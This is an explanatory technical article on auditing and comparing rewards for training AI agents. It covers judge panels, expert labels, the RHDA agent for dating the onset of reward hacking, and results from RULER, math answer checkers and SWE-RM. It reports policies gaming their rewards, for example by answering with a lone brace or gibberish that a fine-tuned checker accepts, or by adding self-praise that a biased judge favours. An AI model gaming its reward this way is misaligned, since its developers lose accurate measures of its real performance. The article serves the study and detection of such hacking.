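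Hugging Face's documentation suggests using the same scoring code for training and evaluation. This helps find accidental changes in performance, but it can't reveal that a model has learned to exploit a flaw in the code, because the same flaw will also inflate its evaluation score.

If the test answers need a judge, a panel of models from different families is safer than a single judge. It can detect quirks of the training judge, as Mahmoud and colleagues' outside judges did. A panel misses errors that its members share, and adding more judges may not help much, since Gupta and Joshi found that nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. The panel should also compare some attempts without the training rubric, or it will repeat the rubric's omissions.

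Expert labels can reveal errors that all the judges make. The expert should label a random sample of the trained agent's attempts without seeing the scores, so that the developer can calculate the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. If the sample contains 50 failures and the judge passes about 10% of them, the estimated false-positive rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. A random sample can also miss rare faults. If a fault occurs in 1% of attempts, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and it takes about 300 to reduce that chance to 5%. Adding some of the highest-scoring attempts makes an exploit easier to find, but the developer has to exclude those added attempts when calculating the error rates.

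People can label exploits consistently when they know what to look for. Wang and colleagues had five of their paper's authors label 120 responses from CHERRL, the system that adds a known bias to a judge. The responses came from before, around and after the start of hacking. The labelers saw a definition of the feature the judge was biased towards, but not the training step, the reward or each other's labels. All five gave the same label to 85 responses, and at least three agreed on every response. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether people can find an exploit that nobody has defined, which is harder.

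Averaging the judge's scores by position, as Corbitt suggests, takes the least extra work of any audit for RULER, because training already produces the data. If the developer shuffles each group and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, 400 groups give each position's average a standard error of 0.015, so a preference of 0.1 for the first position would be obvious. ART·E's training produced that many groups in 34 steps. The audit detects only position bias. A judge that favours long answers would still have equal averages at every position.

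Reading trajectories can reveal exploits that nobody thought to measure. A sudden jump in reward is an obvious reason to read them, as in the headline writer example. Logging each part of a combined reward separately makes it easier to choose which trajectories to read. If the judge's score has jumped while the programmed check's score has stayed flat, the trajectories with the largest gap between the two are a good place to start. With RULER, the judge's explanations may also show what it has begun to reward.

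But a slow change may never produce a jump, and RULER's average can stay flat while the agent's behaviour changes completely. Developers should therefore also read some attempts at regular intervals. Besides looking at the latest high-scoring outputs, Wang and colleagues suggest identifying a suspicious feature, measuring how common it is at widely spaced training steps, and then reading more closely around the point where it starts to become more common.

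### Finding the start of hacking from training logs

Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent, RHDA, to do this automatically. RHDA receives the prompts, outputs, rubrics and overall scores from a training run, but not the separate clean reward or the added bias. It can read outputs from any step, run statistical checks and write its own analysis programs. It compares early and late outputs, forms a hypothesis about the exploit, and then searches the steps in between to find where the exploit began.

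The team tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which the policy learned to exploit a bonus. The baselines included Claude Code, a general coding agent, with several underlying models, and a simpler monitor that judged three examples at each of 16 evenly spaced steps without comparing the steps. The average errors below are calculated from the published totals and cover only the runs in which a detector raised an alarm.

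| Detector | Runs detected | Average error in steps |
|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 20 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 6 of 6 | 28 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 33 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 6 of 6 | 45 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 6 of 6 | 46 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku | 6 of 6 | 70 |
| Simple monitor | 3 of 6 | 72 |
| Simple monitor with scores | 3 of 6 | 100 |

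Most of the best detector's error came from the run with the layout bonus, where it placed the start at step 383 instead of the reference step, 301. The layout spread so gradually in that run that any start from step 301 to step 443 was plausible. In the other five runs, the detector's average error was about 8 steps. A search cost about 5 cents on average, compared with about $1.50 for Claude Code with Sonnet or Opus.

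The simple monitor's failures suggest that comparing training steps is essential. A friendly closing phrase looks harmless in one answer and becomes suspicious only when nearly every later answer has it. Comparing only the first and last steps isn't enough. In an exploratory run with another model, RHDA recognised the exploit but dated it to the final step, 631, although it had begun around step 116.

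RHDA can date an exploit accurately and still misidentify it. In the medical run with a bonus for self-praise, RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B dated the exploit to within one step but described it as a formatting template. A developer who changed how the judge treats formatting on that basis would leave its bias toward self-praise in place.

These tests don't measure how often RHDA raises false alarms, because every run contained hacking. Each run also had one added bias, which usually left visible traces such as repeated words or phrases. An agent that learns to give plausible but wrong landing times would leave no such pattern. RHDA analysed completed runs, so its results provide little evidence of how soon it would detect hacking during training. Its estimate is most useful for choosing which saved version of the agent to return to after fixing the judge.

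## What direct comparisons show

An audit can reveal that an agent has learned to exploit its reward, but not whether a different reward would have produced a better agent. To find that out, a developer has to train the same model with each reward and test the resulting agents.

### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, both agents should start from the same base model and train on the same tasks with the same budget. A team can count the budget in training steps or in money, and the choice matters when one reward needs a judge to read every attempt. Similar work should also go into each reward. If someone refines a judge's prompt over five trial runs but writes the scoring function in an afternoon, the agent trained with the judge may do better only because of the extra work.

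The final measure used to compare the trained agents should be independent of both rewards. ART·E's answer check would favour an inbox assistant trained on it, and RULER's judge would favour one trained with RULER. Grading by people who knew nothing about either reward would be fairer.

Training runs also vary by chance. Suppose the scores of repeated runs with the same reward have a standard deviation of 2 points. With $n$ runs per reward, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

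$$2\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

If scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two rewards has a standard error of 2.8 points with one run each, so a lead of 2 points could easily be luck. Bringing the standard error down to 1 point takes eight runs per reward. Few teams can afford that many, so a published lead of a point or two is usually weak evidence by itself.

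### RULER's launch results

In the launch announcement, kcorbitt reported that small Qwen 2.5 models trained with RULER beat the best prompted frontier model on all four production tasks. On three of them, they also beat models trained with hand-written rewards, though OpenPipe's documentation describes these leads as slight. The product page for the hosted version describes OpenPipe as "matching or exceeding" hand-written rewards on three of four benchmarks, which implies that RULER did worse on the fourth.

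The comparison with frontier models shows that RULER's scores are good enough to train on. It doesn't compare different rewards, though, and only the small models had been trained on the tasks, as in the comparison of ART·E with o3. The o3 result on the customer-support task also looks odd, and a reader of the launch thread asked how o3 could do so much worse than Qwen. A strong model may score very badly because its prompt left out a convention that the test depends on, such as the format of a tool call. The gap would then exaggerate the difference in ability.

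The comparison with hand-written rewards is more relevant to developers, but it covers only four tasks. If the two kinds of reward were equally good and each task were a coin toss, RULER would still win at least three of the four tasks 31% of the time. The leads were also slight, which makes the result less convincing. Neither the announcement nor the documentation gives the number of training runs per task or explains how OpenPipe scored the trained models.

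The hand-written rewards in the comparison also came from OpenPipe, which had a new product to promote. The company had put a lot of work into ART·E's reward, so the baselines weren't necessarily weak, but another team might have written better or worse ones. No outside team appears to have published a replication. The results make it plausible that one general rubric can come close to a task-specific reward on some agent tasks, but they don't establish that it is better.

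RULER would still be the better choice after a near-tie if it took much less work. OpenPipe itself estimates that RULER makes development two to three times faster. Its product page compares hours spent on more than 50 lines of scoring code with a single line that calls RULER, but leaves out the time a developer spends on the system prompt, on checking the judge's scores and on building a test set. Corbitt put the work on ART·E at about a week for one engineer. If RULER made all of that two to three times faster, it would save about half to two-thirds of the week. The real saving would probably be smaller, because part of the week went on work that any reward would need.

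### Checking mathematical answers with rules and models

Mathematics allows cleaner comparisons because researchers can test the trained models on problems with known answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO in several runs on the same problems, changing only the program or model that checked its answers.

The first test measured the checkers' accuracy on 8,000 answers labelled by GPT-4o, whose labels closely matched those of human annotators. When a rule-based checker accepted an answer, the answer was right more than 99% of the time. But the rule-based checkers rejected 14% of the right answers on average. For example, a rule may fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours". They rejected a larger share of right answers on harder datasets and outside mathematics. On general science questions, Hugging Face's Math-Verify, a widely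 used rule-based checker, accepted only 47% of the right answers.

In the hybrid checker, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model rechecks the answers that Math-Verify rejects. The team also tried a version of this model that they had fine-tuned to check answers. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests for the best saved version of the model from each training run.

| Checker | Accuracy | Reward hacking |
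|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0% | |
| Rules alone | 55.0% | Not seen |
| Rules, then the small model | 57.3% | Not seen |
| Rules, then the fine-tuned small model | 55.6% | From about iteration 450 |

Adding the second look to the rules raised accuracy by 2.3 points and training time by 25.7%. The extra time doesn't explain the gain, because training longer with the rules alone didn't close the gap. Rad and colleagues' theory that missed right answers only slow learning doesn't apply here, because Math-Verify rejects the same formats every time, so the policy never gets credit for right answers written in them. A lead of 2.3 points could be chance in one pair of runs, but the hybrid also beat the rules on another mathematics dataset and, by 3.6 points, on general science questions.

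Cai and colleagues, by contrast, found that accepting rechecked answers directly made the policies slightly worse. Rechecking helps only if most of the initially rejected answers it accepts are right. In Huang and colleagues' static test on problems like those they used for training, about 70% of these answers were right.

Fine-tuning made the small model more accurate on ordinary answers but easier to exploit. Among answers the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. During training, however, the policy learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish, and the checker accepted these as correct. The training reward surged while the policy's real success rate, as measured by GPT-4o, which the team used as a gold reward, fell steeply. The 55.6% in the table comes from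 the best saved version and doesn't reflect this later collapse.

The original small model could also be fooled. In a separate test with deliberately bad answers, it accepted 24% of those that contained only an empty symbol. The team suspects that the policy wasn't strong enough to discover this weakness during training. xVerify-3B, a checker that gives verdicts without written reasoning, accepted at most about 1% of the bad answers in each of six main types of attack. The team found no reward hacking when they trained a policy with it.

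In all these checkers, the language model only compares the final answer with a reference answer, as the judge in ART·E's hand-written reward does. The results support adding a language model to a hand-written check that rejects correct answers. They don't show what happens when a judge has to generate its own criteria for a good attempt.

### RLLM and answers that are hard to check

Rules have more trouble when the answer is an equation, a matrix or another mathematical object that people can write in many ways. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) collected 168 cases in which Math-Verify and o3 disagreed about whether such an answer matched the reference. According to human labels, o3 was right in 94% of them. This figure isn't o3's overall accuracy, because it covers only disagreements.

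*RLLM*, by Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, compares three kinds of reward for training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. The first came from Math-Verify, and the second came from scalar reward models, which output a score without written reasoning. The third came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge that reasons about each attempt before scoring it. The team had first trained this judge on 18,774 of the policy's own answers, which GPT-OSS-120B had marked right or wrong.

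There were two sets of 3,000 training problems, one with answers that are easy for rules to check and one with answers that are hard for them to check. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics competitions after training. The untrained policy scored 35.2%.

| Reward | Uses reference answers | Trained on easy-to-check problems | Trained on hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | Yes | 39.6% | 35.7% |
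| Trained judge | Yes | 40.9% | 43.2% |
| Scalar reward model | No | 37.3% | 36.0% |
| Trained judge | No | 41.2% | 43.4% |

The judge's largest lead over the rules, 7.5 points, was on the hard-to-check problems. The team chose those problems because a rule-based checker couldn't reliably verify their answers, so, unsurprisingly, the policy learned almost nothing from Math-Verify on them. On the easy-to-check problems, the judge led by only 1.3 points, which could be chance.

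A fairer comparison uses each reward on the problems that suit it. Training with Math-Verify then gives 39.6%, and training with the judge gives 43.2%. This 3.6-point lead reflects a practical advantage of the judge, because developers can use it to train on problems they would otherwise have to leave out. The final tests are reasonably independent of the judge because the competition problems have numerical answers.

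The judge's lead over scalar reward models is harder to interpret, because the judge had 32 billion parameters and the scalar models had 7 or 8 billion. A policy trained with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, without special training for that role, scored 35.7%, no better than the 36.1% reached with the best scalar model. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own attempts, it reached 38.8%. Neither writing out reasoning before scoring nor using a larger judge therefore guarantees a better reward, and the choice of model seems to matter more.

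An ordinary Qwen3-32B with a suitable prompt provided most of the trained judge's benefit. It brought the policy to 41.9%, compared with 43.4% for the trained judge. The extra 1.5 points required substantial hardware, since training the judge took 128 H200 GPUs in addition to the 64 used to train each policy. Judges trained on other models' answers became more accurate on those answers but didn't improve the policy in the same way. A developer who changes the policy may therefore have to retrain the judge.

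Reference answers raised the trained judge's accuracy on a validation set from 81% to 92%, but the policy did no better. They would probably help the inbox assistant, because a large model can often solve a competition problem itself and notice that a small model's answer is wrong, but it can't work out when a colleague's flight lands without seeing the email.

The team also trained Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary user requests, this time with the model comparing its own replies in pairs. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o compares replies, the trained model's win rate was 49.2%, against 47.2% when trained with the better of two scalar reward models. On creative writing, training with one of the scalar models did slightly better than self-comparison, at 15.8% against 14.7%. The comparison did not include a hand-written reward.

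### Learned rewards and unit tests for software agents

A model answers a mathematics problem in a single reply, while an agent that repairs software may take up to a hundred steps. The agent's reward usually comes from unit tests, which give no credit for near misses. The tests can also be too narrow or check something unrelated to the reported fault.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reward model to score these attempts without running any code. It reads the whole trajectory and the proposed change to the code, then predicts a single word, YES or NO, for whether the agent solved the problem. The score is

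$$\frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

where the two terms are the probabilities that the model gives to each word.

They then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent with different rewards, using GSPO, a close relative of GRPO that clips whole attempts instead of single tokens. In the combined reward, an attempt that passes the tests gets 1 plus the model's score, a finished attempt that fails gets only the score, and an unfinished one gets the score minus 0.5. A passing attempt therefore never ranks below a failing one, but the agent can still learn from groups in which every attempt fails.

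On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 faults from real software projects, the agent trained with the combined reward repaired 54.8% of the faults, compared with 51.8% for the agent trained with tests alone. The difference is only 15 faults, so it could be due to chance. The table shows the results on four other benchmarks.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
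|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and reward model | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Reward model alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The combined reward did best on all four benchmarks, so its lead is probably not due to a lucky set of test questions. It could still be due to a lucky training run, since a single well-trained agent would do better on every benchmark. The reward model alone did about as well as the tests alone. On SWE-bench Verified, it helped the agent improve faster at first but was less effective later, probably because some of its scores were wrong. All these benchmarks use tests to judge success, which may favour agents that were rewarded for passing tests.

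Training the reward model still requires tests. Shum and colleagues trained it on about 100,000 attempts labelled by running tests. Training took around 20 hours on four H100 machines, not counting the work of collecting the attempts. Once trained, the reward model can run on two A100 GPUs and score attempts at tasks that have no tests. Developers who can't gather many tested attempts may get results like those in the last row of the table, where the reward model had only 5,000 training examples.

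An earlier experiment in the same study shows that a reward model can help pick the best of several attempts but still fail as a training reward. Two models used to pick attempts improved success rates by nearly the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. But when used as training rewards, one produced steady progress and the other made training collapse. The model that made training collapse was worse at separating successful attempts from failed ones overall, and its scores were poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.9 didn't mean a 90% chance of success.

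Shum and colleagues blame both poor calibration and poor separation of good and bad attempts, but the experiment can't distinguish their effects. Poor separation is the more likely cause, since an error that is the same for every attempt in a group cancels out. Calibration matters more when a developer adds the score to a test result, because the size of the score then determines its weight.

The study also suggests that prompt length could limit RULER in practice. About three-quarters of the software attempts were between roughly 32,000 and 64,000 tokens long. A judge that reads four of them together would need a prompt of about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, and twice that for a group of eight. A reward model that scores one attempt at a time avoids this problem.

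### Results by type of task

Only a few other agent studies include a hand-written baseline. The last two rows of the table come from *QUBRIC* and the Gran Turismo study. ArenaRL reports gains over another judge, and Lù and colleagues compared judges with rules but did not train an agent with either. None of the independent studies compares a judge that, like RULER's, scores a whole group with a hand-written reward for the same agent.

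| Task | Which reward did better | Result | How the team measured it | Cost to build and run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER's four launch tasks | RULER on three, the hand-written reward apparently on one | Slight leads | OpenPipe's own tests | One line of code and a clear system prompt; a judge reads every attempt |
| Mathematics with short answers | Rules plus a small model, over rules alone | 57.3% against 55.0% | Six tests with known answers | No checker training; 25.7% more training time |
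| Mathematics, easy-to-check training problems | Trained judge, over rules | 40.9% against 39.6% | Five competitions with known answers | 128 GPUs to train the judge; a 32-billion-parameter model scores every attempt |
| Mathematics, hard-to-check training problems | Trained judge, over rules | 43.2% against 35.7% | The same five competitions | The same judge |
| Software repair, combined reward | Tests plus reward model, over tests alone | 54.8% against 51.8% | Tests on 500 real faults | About 100,000 tested attempts and 20 hours on four H100 machines; tests and a reward model score every attempt |
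| Software tasks, single reward | Reward model and tests about equal | From 0.3 points behind tests to 1.3 ahead | Four benchmarks scored by tests | The same reward model, but no tests during agent training |
| Shopping conversations | Generated criteria, over checkable rewards alone | 67.6 against 55.1 | Amazon's own test and scoring | A model writes criteria for each request; a judge applies them |
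| Simulated racing | Experts' reward, over generated code with human feedback | Generated code placed better in 3 of 10 searches | Race results | About 40 days of trial training per search, plus a person's feedback each round |
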